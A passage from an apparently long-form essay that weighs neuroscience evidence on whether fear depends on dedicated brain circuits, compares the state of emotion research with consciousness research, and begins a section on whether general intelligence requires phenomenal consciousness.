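Basic emotion theorists think that people inherit a small set of distinct emotions, usually including fear, anger, disgust, sadness and happiness. The psychologist Paul Ekman argued that each has its own facial expression and pattern of bodily changes. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp traced them to dedicated circuits beneath the cortex, which people share with other mammals. As *Specific and segregated changes to the functional connectome* explains, the evidence for these circuits is that animals still express emotions after severe damage to the cortex, and that electrical stimulation below the cortex produces different emotional behaviour at different sites. On Panksepp's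 account, the same circuit should be active whenever anyone is afraid, and stimulating it should produce fear. Ekman's version predicts less about the brain, because an inherited emotion could have a characteristic effect on the heart and skin without having its own place in the brain.

Appraisal theorists such as the psychologist Klaus Scherer think one event can frighten one person, excite another and leave a third indifferent because each evaluates it differently. A woman who hears a noise, for example, registers that it is new, that it matters to her and that she may not be able to deal with its cause. If she then remembers that she left the cat downstairs, her evaluation changes and her fear turns to irritation. If these theorists are right, brain activity should follow the separate evaluations, in a fixed order, more closely than it follows words like "fear". In 2008 Didier Grandjean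 and Scherer reported electrical recordings from the scalp that fitted such a sequence. But *The brain basis of emotion* (Lindquist, Wager and colleagues, 2012), the main review of emotion imaging, left appraisal theories out because few researchers had tested them in the brain.

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, one of Lindquist's co-authors, thinks brains construct emotions from more general ingredients. The first is "core affect", the brain's running summary of the state of the body, which people sometimes experience as feeling good or bad, and calm or worked up. The brain then uses past experience to interpret that state, so it may interpret a pounding heart as fear in a dark house, excitement before a first date, or a symptom in a doctor's waiting room. Words help, because instances of fear have so little in common that people rely largely on the word "fear" to group them. If Barrett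 is right, the same general networks should be active in every emotion and in much unemotional thinking, and no single pattern of activity should appear every time someone is afraid.

LeDoux uses the word "fear" only for the conscious experience. He thinks that a survival circuit can make a person freeze without feeling afraid, and that the person feels afraid when other systems, mostly in the cortex, represent that they themselves are in danger. This view is related to higher-order theories of consciousness. It predicts that someone who has lost part of the survival circuit might still be able to feel fear.

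Panksepp and LeDoux disagreed about whether activity in the survival circuit is enough for an animal to feel anything. Tracing more of the circuit's connections would not settle this, because they could agree about every connection and still disagree about feeling.

### How a rat learns to fear a tone

The strongest evidence for dedicated circuits comes from fear conditioning, much of it from LeDoux's laboratory. An experimenter plays a tone and then gives a rat a mild electric shock. After a few repetitions, the rat freezes when it hears the tone alone.

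The learning depends on the amygdala, a structure deep in each side of the brain. Signals from the tone reach its lateral part through the thalamus, directly or by way of the auditory cortex, and signals from the shock reach some of the same neurons. When the two signals arrive together, the connections that carry the tone signal grow stronger, until the tone alone can activate those neurons. These neurons send signals to the central amygdala, which activates one region that makes the rat freeze and another that raises its blood pressure.

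Experiments that damage or stimulate the amygdala support this account. *Role of the Amygdala in the Complex Relationship Between Sleep and Anxiety* reports that destroying the amygdala's central and basolateral parts impairs fear learning in rodents. Lindquist and colleagues cite experiments in which electrically stimulating the amygdala made rats retreat.

People learn in much the same way. The human amygdala responds more to a neutral tone once an experimenter has paired it with a burst of unpleasant noise. In 1995 Antoine Bechara and colleagues tested S.M., a woman who had lost the amygdala on both sides of her brain to a rare illness. They showed her coloured slides, some of which came just before a blast from a boat horn. She could say afterwards which colour went with the horn, but her palms did not sweat when she saw it. A patient with damage to the hippocampus, a structure important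 for memory, sweated at the right colour but could not say which one it was.

The amygdala attaches a bodily reaction to a warning sign, while other structures store the fact that it is a warning. The amygdala does not account for all defensive behaviour, even in rats. Lindquist and colleagues point out that rats can avoid a place where they met a threat, or kick bedding towards the threat, without relying on the amygdala.

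### Switching on a defensive state

Textbooks long described the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, as a relay for signals from the amygdala. David Anderson's group at the California Institute of Technology tested this by bypassing the amygdala. In *Ventromedial hypothalamic neurons control a defensive emotion state* (Kunwar, Zelikowsky and colleagues, 2015), the group gave one type of hypothalamic neuron in mice a light-sensitive protein, so that blue light from an implanted optical fibre would make those neurons fire.

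When the researchers turned on the light for ten seconds, the mice froze within about half a second, although nothing in the cage had changed. After about eight seconds, about half of them began to run and jump wildly, as rodents do when a threat is very close. Running and jumping took about five times as much light as freezing. Mice without the light-sensitive protein carried on as before.

The group had earlier proposed four marks of an emotional state: it varies in strength, it is good or bad for the animal, it affects many kinds of behaviour, and it outlasts whatever caused it. Kunwar and colleagues found all four, which indicates that the hypothalamus does more than relay signals. Mice also learned to behave defensively where they had received the stimulation, and mice that had lost these neurons defended themselves less in several situations.

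Whether the light produced an emotion depends on whether the four marks are enough to identify one. A burglar alarm would have most of them if it got louder the longer a door stayed open, had sensors in several rooms, and kept ringing after the burglar left. Kunwar and colleagues state that they infer the inner state from the behaviour, and that this inference depends on accepting that emotional states cause behaviour. LeDoux could accept all their results and still call what they found a survival circuit.

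The same laboratory has since examined how such a state can last. In *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) studied a neighbouring group of hypothalamic neurons involved in aggression. A line attractor is a network whose activity can settle at any level along a range and stay near it after the input ends, as a dimmer switch stays where it is set. The mice could not fight because their heads had to stay still under a microscope, so the researchers had them watch other mice fighting, which also activates these neurons. This allowed the researchers to find the neurons whose activity built up and persisted.

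They then removed the fighting mice and stimulated five of those neurons with two-second laser pulses, separated by 20-second pauses. The wider group's activity rose with each of the first three pulses, then stopped rising, but did not fall back to its starting level. When they stimulated five faster-responding neurons instead, the activity jumped and then returned to its previous level. This is good evidence that the hypothalamus can itself maintain the persistent activity. The link to aggression is less direct. It comes from earlier recordings in mice that were free to fight, because stimulation did not visibly change the behaviour of the restrained mice.

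The hypothalamus also appears to help animals overcome fear. When the tone keeps sounding without a shock, an animal gradually stops freezing, which researchers call extinction. *Extinction-recruited prefrontal-hypothalamic pathway encodes positive affect to sustain fear extinction* (Gu, 2026) attributes lasting extinction in a mouse model of post-traumatic stress to a pathway from the prefrontal cortex to the hypothalamus that encodes positive affect. If so, mice may gain a positive emotional state during extinction as well as losing their fear.

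### The search for emotion centres in people

Since the 1990s, scientists have put thousands of people in brain scanners and shown them frightened faces, disgusting pictures or sad films. Many researchers expected to find a region for each emotion. The leading candidates were the amygdala for fear, the anterior insula for disgust, the orbitofrontal cortex for anger and the anterior cingulate cortex for sadness.

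Lindquist and colleagues pooled about 15 years of this research in a meta-analysis. They counted a region as the seat of an emotion only if its activity rose both consistently (whenever people experienced that emotion or perceived it in others) and specifically (for no other emotion). According to *Basic Emotions in Human Neuroscience*, they looked for such regions by comparing activity for each emotion with the average for the other four.

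No region was active for only one emotion. The results for the amygdala fit especially poorly with the idea that it is a fear centre. It was more consistently active when people saw fear in others than when they saw other emotions. But when people felt afraid themselves, it was no more active than chance would predict, and it was more reliably active when they felt disgusted. Lindquist and colleagues suggest that the amygdala responds to things that are new, uncertain or important. This would explain the pattern, because experimenters often use strange pictures to study fear and disgust.

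The evidence did not support the idea that the insula is a disgust centre either. Part of it was also active when people were angry, and other studies had found it active when people moved, had full stomachs or had orgasms. It seems to be involved in awareness of the body, which disgust requires.

This is strong evidence against a simple map with one region per emotion. It is weaker evidence against dedicated circuits, because the method was too coarse to detect small ones. The analysis treated any activity within 10 millimetres as being in the same place. In mice, the hypothalamic neurons that trigger freezing sit directly above the ones that drive aggression, and a scanner with that resolution could not separate the human equivalents. The analysis also tested single regions, whereas Panksepp had proposed networks.

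Lindquist and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison between the two theories was also uneven. The idea of emotion centres made a strict prediction that could easily fail, while their own theory required only that several emotions share some regions. In 2010, Katherine Vytal and Stephan Hamann had reached nearly the opposite conclusion from an overlapping set of studies. They asked whether activity differs reliably between emotions, which is easier to show than that a region serves only one.

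### Patient S.M. and the carbon dioxide test

The case of a patient known as S.M. seemed to be the best evidence that fear depends on the amygdala. Researchers at the University of Iowa exposed her to snakes, spiders, horror films and a haunted house, and none of them frightened her. She had not been afraid even when someone held her up at knifepoint, and she had felt no terror since her illness began in adolescence.

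All of those threats came from outside her body. Justin Feinstein, John Wemmie and colleagues then tested a threat from inside the body, according to the University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal* (2013). They asked S.M. and two other women with amygdala damage to take a single breath of air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which makes people feel for up to a minute that they are suffocating. Wemmie expected little reaction, because he had found that the amygdala in mice detects carbon dioxide and produces fear.

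All three women panicked. They gasped, their hearts raced, and they tried to tear off their masks. S.M. cried for help. Afterwards the women described the experience as panic and said it was completely new to them. Only 3 of 12 healthy volunteers panicked on the same test. If amygdala damage made no difference, there would be only about a 4% chance that all three patients would be among the six people who panicked. This gives some support to the researchers' suggestion that a healthy amygdala restrains panic, but the study included only three patients.

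Before the test, the patients were calm, but many of the healthy volunteers had begun to sweat and their hearts had sped up. An intact amygdala apparently helps people fear something that is about to happen, although they can panic without an intact amygdala once it happens.

The experiment shows that people can feel intense fear without a working amygdala. *Subregional Shape Alterations in the Amygdala in Patients with Panic Disorder* notes that a person with such damage can also have unprovoked panic attacks. This is consistent with LeDoux's account, which places felt fear outside the amygdala, and with Barrett's prediction that different instances of fear use different parts of the brain. Basic emotion theorists can reasonably reply that suffocation has its own circuit, perhaps in the brainstem. That reply keeps the idea of dedicated circuits, but only by accepting more than one for fear.

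### What classifiers can tell from a brain scan

After the search for single regions failed, researchers began looking for patterns spread across the whole brain. They train classifiers, programs like the one the Cogitate team used to tell faces from objects, and test them on scans not used in training.

Philip Kragel and Kevin LaBar (2015) used films and music to put people into several emotional states and found that a classifier could tell them apart better than chance. Heini Saarimäki and colleagues (2016) did the same for six basic emotions, using short films in some experiments and asking people to imagine emotional situations in others. Their classifier still worked when trained on one method and tested on the other, and when tested on new people. They concluded that basic emotions have distinct neural signatures.

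Barrett's side accepts that classifiers work. *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses* describes one built by the group she leads with the neuroscientist Tor Wager. Given a published study, it was right 66% of the time about which of five emotions the study had investigated, compared with 20% for guessing. But Barrett denies that such success reveals a fixed signature of fear, meaning a pattern that is present whenever someone is afraid.

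An invented example shows how both could be true. It consists of six scans of a brain with only three areas, each either active (1) or inactive (0).

| Scan | Area A | Area B | Area C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fear 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fear 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Average for fear** | **0.67** | **0.67** | **0.67** |
| Anger 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Anger 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Anger 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
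| **Average for anger** | **0.33** | **0.33** | **0.33** |

A classifier that labels each scan by whether it is closer to the average fear scan or the average anger scan gets all six right. In the average fear scan, all three areas are equally active at two-thirds strength. None of the individual scans shows that pattern, so it would be misleading to present the average as a picture of "fear in the brain". No area is active in every fear scan, and each area is also active in one of the anger scans.

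The example only partly supports Barrett's view. Each fear scan has two active areas and each anger scan has only one, so the fear scans do have something in common. A classifier can succeed on new scans only by using some regularity. Saarimäki's classifier worked across people and methods, so the regularity it used must be fairly general.

Classifiers that recognise fear from brain activity may be detecting the concept of fear rather than the emotion, because people who watch a frightening film or imagine a frightening scene are probably also thinking about the concept. The studies also use typical stimuli, so a classifier that recognises fear of a horror film might fail on a patient's fear of a diagnosis. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, argue from this literature that human brain activity varies from one instance of an emotion to the next, and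 they count this against interpreting consistent emotion representations in a language model as emotions. Such variation seems to be usual, but the classifiers' success shows that it has limits.

Researchers would need to scan the same people many times, in very different kinds of fear, to settle the matter. If one pattern appeared in nearly all of those scans but not during anger or excitement, Barrett would be wrong.

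### The same puff of air for mice and people

Brain scanners are slow, and recordings from single neurons come mostly from animals, which cannot describe how they feel. The psychiatrist Karl Deisseroth's group at Stanford tried to get around both problems by running the same experiment on two species. *Conserved brain-wide emergence of emotional response from sensory experience* (Kauvar, Richman and Liu, 2025) describes the experiment, in which a device that opticians use to test for glaucoma blew a puff of air at the eye. The puff is unpleasant but not painful.

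Mice and people both blinked immediately at each puff, then kept their eyes partly closed for up to a second, well after the puff had ended. The researchers took this slower squint as the emotional part of the response. People called the puffs "very unpleasant". Mice squinted more as the puffs continued and made less effort to get a reward afterwards.

The researchers then gave participants ketamine, at a dose that leaves people awake but detached from what is happening to them. Participants still blinked, but the squint mostly disappeared. They still noticed the puffs but no longer minded them, and one found them "entertaining".

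The team recorded brain activity from epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes, as Cogitate had, and from thousands of individual neurons in mice. In both species, a signal spread across much of the brain almost immediately after the puff. Slower activity then persisted in a smaller set of areas. Ketamine shortened this slower activity but did not affect the fast signal. In people, neither ordinary blinking nor the sound of the device when it was pointed away from the face produced the pattern.

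Kauvar and colleagues found that the slow activity in mice behaved like water in a leaking bucket. Each puff adds some, and some drains away before the next. If each puff adds one unit and a fraction r is left when the next puff arrives, the level after n puffs is

1 + r + r² + … + r^(n−1)

Eight puffs bring the level to almost 2 when r is 0.5, but to only 1.11 when r is 0.1, hardly more than after a single puff. These values are only illustrations, but the researchers could reproduce the effect of different doses by changing only the rate of the leak. They propose that an emotion needs activity that lasts long enough to build up and combine with other information, and that ketamine makes that activity fade too fast.

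The human evidence is more limited than the main finding suggests. The team analysed brain recordings from only seven of the 14 patients who received comparable doses and the air puffs. It chose those seven because ketamine had significantly reduced their squint and the squint had then come back. This is a sensible way to study how the effect works when it occurs, but it leaves out the most useful comparison, which is with the other seven patients. If ketamine also shortened the slow activity in those patients, whose squint did not change in the same way, the link between that activity and the emotional response would be much weaker.

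Barrett made a different objection in Central Florida Public Media's *To get from experience to emotion, the brain hits 'sustain'* (2025). Brain activity also persists when people concentrate or remember something, and ketamine interferes with those states too, so the slow signal may not be specific to emotion. In one of the study's control experiments, ketamine also shortened the lasting response of mice to a neutral tone, which supports her objection. Persistence may therefore be necessary for an emotional state without being what makes it emotional. Kauvar and colleagues themselves suggest that brief signals may turn into lasting ones in the same way in vision.

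Other researchers questioned whether a puff of air causes an emotion at all. In The Transmitter's *Eye puffs prompt separable sensory, affective brain responses in mice, people*, Luiz Pessoa of the University of Maryland doubted it. Ralph Adolphs of the California Institute of Technology wanted tests of whether a nasty smell or picture produces the same slow activity, and whether a signal that merely predicts the puff can produce it. Deisseroth replied that the people in the study had described an emotional response, and that psychiatrists rely on such descriptions every day. That is a fair answer for the people, but the mice gave no such descriptions, and LeDoux does not think that similar behavior can show that a mouse feels what a person feels.

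### Whether "fear" names one kind of brain state

Few researchers now dispute that the amygdala is central to learning about external threats, or that no single region produces all fear. Most also agree that emotional reactions involve many parts of the brain and can outlast their causes. But an old division remains. *Symptomatic Emotional Responses and Changes in Networks Elicited by Direct Electrical Stimulation*, published in 2025, introduces the field as a contest between those who assign emotions to particular brain regions or networks and those who think the brain constructs them.

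The evidence is against fear depending on a single brain circuit. A rat needs its amygdala to fear a tone, but S.M. panicked without one. Lindquist and colleagues cite experiments in which people preparing to speak in public, which many find terrifying, showed less activity in the amygdala than usual. Even threats from outside the body can involve different circuits. Kunwar and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which silencing the hypothalamic neurons they studied made mice less defensive towards a predator, but not towards an aggressive mouse or an electric shock. In their own experiment, mice that had lost these neurons altogether were less defensive in a wider range of situations, so it is still unclear how specialised the brain's circuits are for particular threats.

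"Fear" could still name one kind of state. Coins, banknotes and bank balances are all money because they serve the same function, though they have no material in common. Anderson's four marks define emotional states by their function, and on that approach, states in different circuits could all be fear if they organise an animal's defence against danger. Barrett would object that people in fear sometimes run, sometimes freeze and sometimes laugh, so the function varies too, and that these cases are united by the concept people apply to them. In LeDoux's usage, a rat's freezing shows that a survival circuit is active, but not whether the rat is afraid.

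## Whether emotion is better understood than consciousness

One argument for pessimism about brain science treats emotion as the easier case. If neuroscientists cannot explain even that, they must be a long way from explaining consciousness. Set out in full, it runs:

1. Emotion has a functional part, the changes in body and behaviour that make up an emotional state, and this part should be easier to explain than experience.
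2. Neuroscientists have not settled even the functional part.
3. Consciousness is harder to explain than emotion.
4. So an account of consciousness is further off than an account of emotion, which is itself far off.

A researcher who traced every step from a tone to a rat's muscles would have explained why the rat freezes, whether or not it feels anything. In Chalmers's terms, explaining the freezing is an easy problem.

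But consciousness has a functional part too. Explaining how a driver's glimpse of the fuel gauge comes to guide her reasoning, steering and speech is also an easy problem. The argument compares the functional part of emotion with the felt part of consciousness, which is bound to make consciousness look harder. A fair comparison would match emotional states with access consciousness, and feelings with other experiences, such as the pain of a toothache.

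### What "understood" should mean

Whether scientists have settled how emotional states work depends on what counts as settling it. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested the methods of neuroscience on a chip that engineers already understand completely. The chip was the MOS 6502 from the 1970s, which ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. Enthusiasts had photographed it under a microscope and worked out how all 3,510 transistors were connected. Jonas and Kording could therefore simulate every transistor while the chip loaded Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall, which gave them more complete data than anyone has about a brain.

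They then removed the transistors one at a time, much as researchers study the effects of brain damage. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. A few hundred more stopped only one or two games. These transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add numbers, that one game needed while loading and another did not, but a researcher might have mistaken one of them for a "Donkey Kong transistor".

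Other methods were misleading in similar ways. The activity of some transistors closely followed the brightness of the last dot drawn on the screen, although none of them directly controlled it. Average activity in small areas of the chip had rhythms that resembled brain waves but were by-products of the chip's work. A statistical test for influence between regions found some real connections and missed others.

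An engineering student can explain what the chip does, but none of the methods produced this explanation. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, switches on the circuit that carries it out (one that adds two numbers, for example) and stores the result. The adding circuit consists of logic gates, each made of a few transistors.

Jonas and Kording discuss two standards for understanding. The biologist Yuri Lazebnik proposed that people understand a system when they can repair it. The neuroscientist David Marr wanted an explanation of what problem the system solves, what procedure it uses, and how its physical parts carry out that procedure. A working simulation meets neither standard, since Jonas and Kording had a perfect one before they began their analysis. Similarly, *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) notes that researchers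 can simulate artificial neural networks completely but mostly admit they do not understand them. It also finds Marr's levels of explanation too vague for a formal test, so there is no agreed threshold for understanding.

Many neuroscientists disliked the comparison. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called it "provocative, but misleading". Brains have spare circuits that can take over from damaged ones, and they rewire themselves whenever they learn. He saw no reason why methods suited to an evolved brain should work on a chip designed by a small team. But some of these differences make brains harder to study. For instance, if another circuit can take over, removing a part may reveal nothing about what it did.

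A better objection is that the experiment did not test the methods fairly. The simulated chip only loaded the games and never played them, whereas a good experimenter tries to isolate one ability at a time. The neuroscience course Neuro4ML suggests studying the transistors only while a player moves left, to find out how pressing the controller moves the figure on the screen. Jonas and Kording agree that isolating a single operation would have helped, but say this is extremely difficult in brains.

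Michael Lewicki of Case Western Reserve University told Communications of the ACM that the failure of a few neuroscientists does not show that a whole field, working for decades with specialised tools and theories, would fail. He agreed that more data would not be enough. Astronomers, for example, had detailed records of the planets' movements long before Newton explained them. The brain may also have no explanation as tidy as an engineer's explanation of a computer. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that nobody knows whether the brain is a hierarchy of modules.

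The amygdala seemed to be the brain's fear centre until patient S.M., who had lost hers to disease, panicked after inhaling carbon dioxide. "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" shows how damage to a part can mislead researchers in a similar way. Disabling certain transistors in a simulated chip stopped Donkey Kong from running but not the other games tested, even though those transistors were not specific to Donkey Kong.

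Neuroscientists can explain how a rat learns to fear a tone much better than they can explain consciousness. They have identified the problem the rat's brain solves (predicting a shock), the procedure it uses (strengthening a connection when two signals arrive together) and the neurons involved. By Marr's standard, they understand this simple kind of learning fairly well. They have no comparable account of a patient's fear of a diagnosis, which depends on what she knows about the illness and what she stands to lose.

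### The parts neuroscientists can already explain

In *Could AI become conscious?*, the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell (2026) says he thinks his colleagues understand more than pessimists admit. He was replying to a *Nature* article about machines, but much of his argument concerns brains. He lists functions that researchers can explain as operations as well as locate in the brain: gathering evidence until it reaches a threshold, combining sensory input with expectations, using reward signals to guide learning and pain signals to guide behaviour, and controlling wakefulness and arousal.

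Evidence gathering shows what he means. Suppose someone must decide whether a cloud of flickering dots is drifting left or right. A single glimpse is unreliable, so a circuit could keep a running total, adding 1 for each glimpse that suggests left and subtracting 1 for each that suggests right, and answer when the total reaches +3 or −3. If each glimpse is correct 60% of the time, the circuit will answer correctly about 77% of the time, after an average of about eight glimpses. Raising the threshold to 5 increases its accuracy to about 88%, but it then needs an average of about 19 glimpses. Anyone who understands this operation can predict how changing the threshold will affect speed and accuracy, even without knowing which neurons keep the total.

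Timothy Behrens of Oxford gave more examples in an interview with Mitchell, in *Reverse engineering neural circuits; success stories from computational neuroscience*, including the circuits that track a fly's heading, track a rodent's position as it moves, and enable zebra finches to learn to sing. Behrens suggested that this work succeeded because the problems involve few variables, and because they are so basic to survival that evolution may have built the solutions into the wiring.

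Both reasons also apply to a rat's fear of a tone, but they suggest that researchers have explained the easiest cases first. Mitchell and Behrens suspect that much more of the brain works this way than most people think, but nobody yet knows how much. Mitchell's list is good evidence that the functional part of emotion isn't a complete mystery, but it doesn't show that emotion is better understood than consciousness. The list includes reward, pain and arousal signals, which belong mainly to the study of emotion, but also the gathering of evidence until something reaches awareness, which is part of access consciousness.

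### Comparing the two fields

The two fields have different strengths.

| Measure | Emotion | Consciousness | Which is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Classifiers can tell basic emotions apart in new people, mostly using typical films and imagined scenes. | PCI put 36 of 38 minimally conscious patients above its cut-off. Rival theories failed some of their own predictions in the Cogitate experiment. | Consciousness, at detecting the state |
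| Intervention | Activating one type of neuron makes a mouse freeze within about half a second. | Anaesthetics and brainstem damage remove consciousness. Stimulating the thalamus can rouse an anaesthetised monkey. | Emotion, in precision |
| Agreement on what is being explained | Researchers disagree about whether a freezing rat is afraid. | Many want to explain "what it is like", but some deny that this names anything separate from brain function. | Neither |
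| Explanation of felt quality | No accepted explanation. | No accepted explanation. | Neither |

Consciousness research predicts better than emotion research because doctors have a single numerical index of consciousness that works across sleep, anaesthesia and brain injury. Emotion researchers still dispute what their classifiers detect, and they have no similar index to show whether a patient who cannot speak is frightened.

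Interventions can greatly change both emotion and consciousness. *A review of the sufficient conditions for consciousness* (Coppola, 2023) describes patients in whom electrical stimulation deep in the brain caused severe depression or intense pleasure. It also cites three independent studies in which stimulating the thalamus of anaesthetised monkeys made their brain activity more like that of waking monkeys, and the animals began to move and follow things with their eyes. But raising or lowering wakefulness is a crude form of control. Emotion researchers have finer control over emotional states, at least in mice, where they can sustain a particular pattern of activity by stimulating five chosen neurons. This does not establish what the mouse feels, if anything.

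Researchers in both fields disagree deeply about what they are studying. Millership's *Affect Over Essence* reports on a conference where the psychologist Susan Blackmore noted that consciousness has no universally accepted definition. The philosopher Keith Frankish argued there that consciousness has no private essence to explain, and that researchers should study how things affect a creature and how it reacts. If he is right, a complete account of those effects and reactions would leave nothing about toothache or fear unexplained. Emotion researchers mostly argue about which of those reactions should be called "emotion".

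### Theories that start with feeling

Affect-first theories reject the separation of emotion from consciousness that this comparison assumes, because they hold that feelings such as pain, hunger and fear are the oldest and most basic form of consciousness. Panksepp thought that the circuits beneath the cortex produce felt emotions as well as emotional behaviour. *When does consciousness arise?* explains that Damasio traces consciousness to "homeostatic" feelings, which register how well the body is keeping itself alive.

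The neuropsychologist Mark Solms gives one of the fullest arguments for explaining consciousness through feeling. In *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, Solms (2019) argues that researchers chose the wrong example when they began with vision. People can perceive and learn things without being conscious of them, so he thinks explaining perception will never explain why some of it is conscious. An unfelt feeling, however, makes no sense to him. He locates the function of feeling in how the upper brainstem keeps the body within safe limits. On his account, an animal feels worse when its brain expects to become less certain of meeting the body's needs, and better when its brain expects to become more certain.

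Solms also offers a reason why these signals should be felt. *Consciousness, Cortex, and Neuropsychoanalysis* (Ing, Uttarwar and colleagues, 2024) reports his argument that an animal cannot add its needs into one total, because no amount of water makes up for a lack of sleep, so each need must have its own quality. This is a good reason for the brain to keep the signals distinct, but distinct signals need not be felt. A car has separate warning lights for oil and fuel, and nobody thinks it feels anything when they light up. Solms's point that nobody can have an unfelt feeling is true by definition, but LeDoux would reply that an animal can be in a defensive state without having a feeling.

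#### Life without a cortex

Affect-first theorists also have evidence from brain damage. Merker (2007), in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*, starts from the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and Herbert Jasper's work on about 750 operations for epilepsy. The patients were awake under local anaesthetic and went on talking while Penfield removed large pieces of cortex. Much smaller injuries in the brainstem can cause a coma. Merker proposes that the upper brainstem brings together what an animal perceives, what it wants and what it could do next, and that this integration is the core of consciousness. In his view, the cortex supplies more elaborate things to be conscious of.

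His most striking evidence comes from children with hydranencephaly, who are born without most of their cortex. Merker spent a week with five of their families. Solms quotes his account of children who smiled, laughed, fussed and cried, preferred familiar people and tunes, and in some cases switched on their favourite toys.

Ing and colleagues object that most of these children do have some cortex. The condition probably results from blocked arteries early in pregnancy, and other arteries supply the back of the brain. In the only scan of its kind, the remaining tissue was taking up glucose, which suggests it was working. A very young brain can also reorganise itself in ways an adult brain cannot.

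Coppola's review answers part of this objection. He describes a girl who could recognise her mother's voice, cry, laugh and play, although radiologists found no cortex in her brain. Cats and rats that lose their cortex as adults, when the brain can no longer reorganise much, still show fear and anger and can learn simple associations. This is good evidence that emotional states do not need a cortex, but weaker evidence about feelings, because the girl and the animals cannot report an experience. Coppola accepts that they might behave this way without experiencing anything. *Affect before diagnosis*, though sympathetic to Panksepp, also concedes that nobody can demonstrate his claim that such states are felt.

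A coma after brainstem damage also does not show that the brainstem produces consciousness. Unplugging a computer stops its calculations, but the plug does not do the calculating. Koch calls the deep brainstem nuclei "enablers" of consciousness in this sense. Ing and colleagues point out that both sides agree the brainstem is necessary but disagree about whether it is enough. Damasio himself thinks it is not, because in his account consciousness also needs images, which come from the cortex, and a sense that those images belong to oneself, which comes from feelings.

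#### The argument from pain

*Pain and the evolutionary origins of subjective experience* (Baron, Minert and Devor, 2025) suggests that consciousness began with pain, and that the cortex started supplying it with complex information much later. In 2026, the neuroscientist Marshall Devor and a colleague published a proposal in *The Neuroscientist* that separates the particular things a person is aware of from "raw sentience", the sense of being someone who is aware, and locates raw sentience in the brainstem. Dolan (2026) summarises the proposal in *Neuroscientists propose a surprising new home for consciousness*.

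Surgeons who stimulate the cortex can make a patient see light or hear sounds, but they almost never cause pain. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* cites a study by Mazzola and colleagues (2012) of 164 people with epilepsy, in which only 60 of 4,160 stimulations (1.4%) caused pain. If pain arose in the cortex, as sight and hearing are supposed to, one might expect stimulation to cause it far more often.

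The figure depends heavily on where the electrodes are. *"First pain" in humans* cites a study in which stimulation caused pain at 17 of 93 sites in the insula, or 18%. *The Role of the Insular Cortex in Pain* reports that researchers have evoked pain in only one other cortical area, and that damage to the insula changes how people perceive pain. If only a small part of the cortex can produce pain, electrodes placed all over the cortex will rarely cause it. Defenders of the brainstem view can reply that stimulating the insula may cause pain by activating regions connected to it, and that the insula also responds to many things other than pain. Dolan also mentions a patient who could still feel pain after extensive damage to the cortical areas thought to process it.

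More generally, a brain region may be involved in a mental function even if stimulating it produces no noticeable effect. Coppola cites a review of 1,537 stimulations in which patients seldom noticed anything when the current reached the prefrontal cortex, yet that region is important for planning. An electrode may easily reproduce the signal for a flash of light but be too crude to reproduce the activity behind a plan or a pain.

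Devor's most direct evidence is a 2001 experiment in which he and a colleague injected tiny amounts of an anaesthetic into one part of the brainstem in rats. The rats temporarily lost consciousness and stopped responding to pain. The result shows how small the crucial area is, but an area that merely enables consciousness could be just as small.

The 2020 review *Towards a comparative science of emotion* called the brainstem hypothesis "a distinctly minority view" that the evidence had not ruled out. That still seems fair, although *Are the roots of consciousness hidden in the ancient deep brain?* (Cottier, 2026) finds that a growing number of researchers take the hypothesis seriously. The failed predictions in the Cogitate experiment give it little support, because the experiment tested only theories about the cortex.

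### Which account would come first

If Solms is right, a theory of consciousness would start by explaining why hunger feels bad, and explain why red looks red later. But if felt fear depends on general systems for conscious experience, as LeDoux holds, explaining it would first require a theory of consciousness. The pessimistic argument puts emotion before consciousness, which is plausible only if "emotion" means the emotional state without the feeling.

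Even if we knew whether emotion or consciousness is harder to explain, we could not infer how long either explanation will take, because nobody can reliably measure how much work remains. The bet that Koch lost was only about finding the neural correlates of consciousness, a more modest goal than solving the hard problem.

The argument is correct that neuroscience has no complete theory of emotion or consciousness, but its description of what is missing is poor. Neuroscientists can explain some functions of each, such as learning to fear a tone or weighing uncertain evidence, but have only partial explanations of more complicated ones. They have no accepted explanation of why any brain state is felt. That one gap appears twice in the argument, once under emotion and again under consciousness.

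## Whether general intelligence needs consciousness

The lack of an explanation for felt experience would hold up AGI only if a machine had to feel something to do the work people do. A machine that did this work would clearly need access consciousness, so the disagreement is about whether it would also need phenomenal consciousness. However, much of the evidence people cite in this disagreement is about access consciousness.

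### The dissociation view

The dissociation view, that general intelligence and phenomenal consciousness can exist without each other, appeals to researchers with different theories of consciousness. The neuroscientist Anil Seth of the University of Sussex thinks consciousness depends on being alive, and Tononi identifies it with integrated information, but both separate what a system does from what, if anything, it experiences. In *The case against conscious AI* (2026), Seth describes today's AI systems as already intelligent in some ways and gives reasons to doubt that they could ever be conscious. Scientific American's *Will Machines Ever Become Conscious?* likewise says that AI may equal human intelligence without matching human experience.

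Integrated information theory provides the strongest case that general intelligence does not need consciousness, because it relies on a calculation rather than an intuition. For example, an engineer could build a machine that reads a string of 0s and 1s and reports whether the number of 1s is odd. In one design, a memory cell holds the answer so far and feeds it back into a gate, which flips the answer whenever a 1 arrives. For strings of eight digits, the engineer could instead put seven gates in a row, each of which combines the result so far with the next digit and passes the new result on. Both designs give the same answer for every eight-digit string. But signals in the row of gates travel only one way, and the theory assigns a Φ (its measure of integrated information) of zero to any such system. If the theory is right, the row of gates cannot experience anything, however well it performs.

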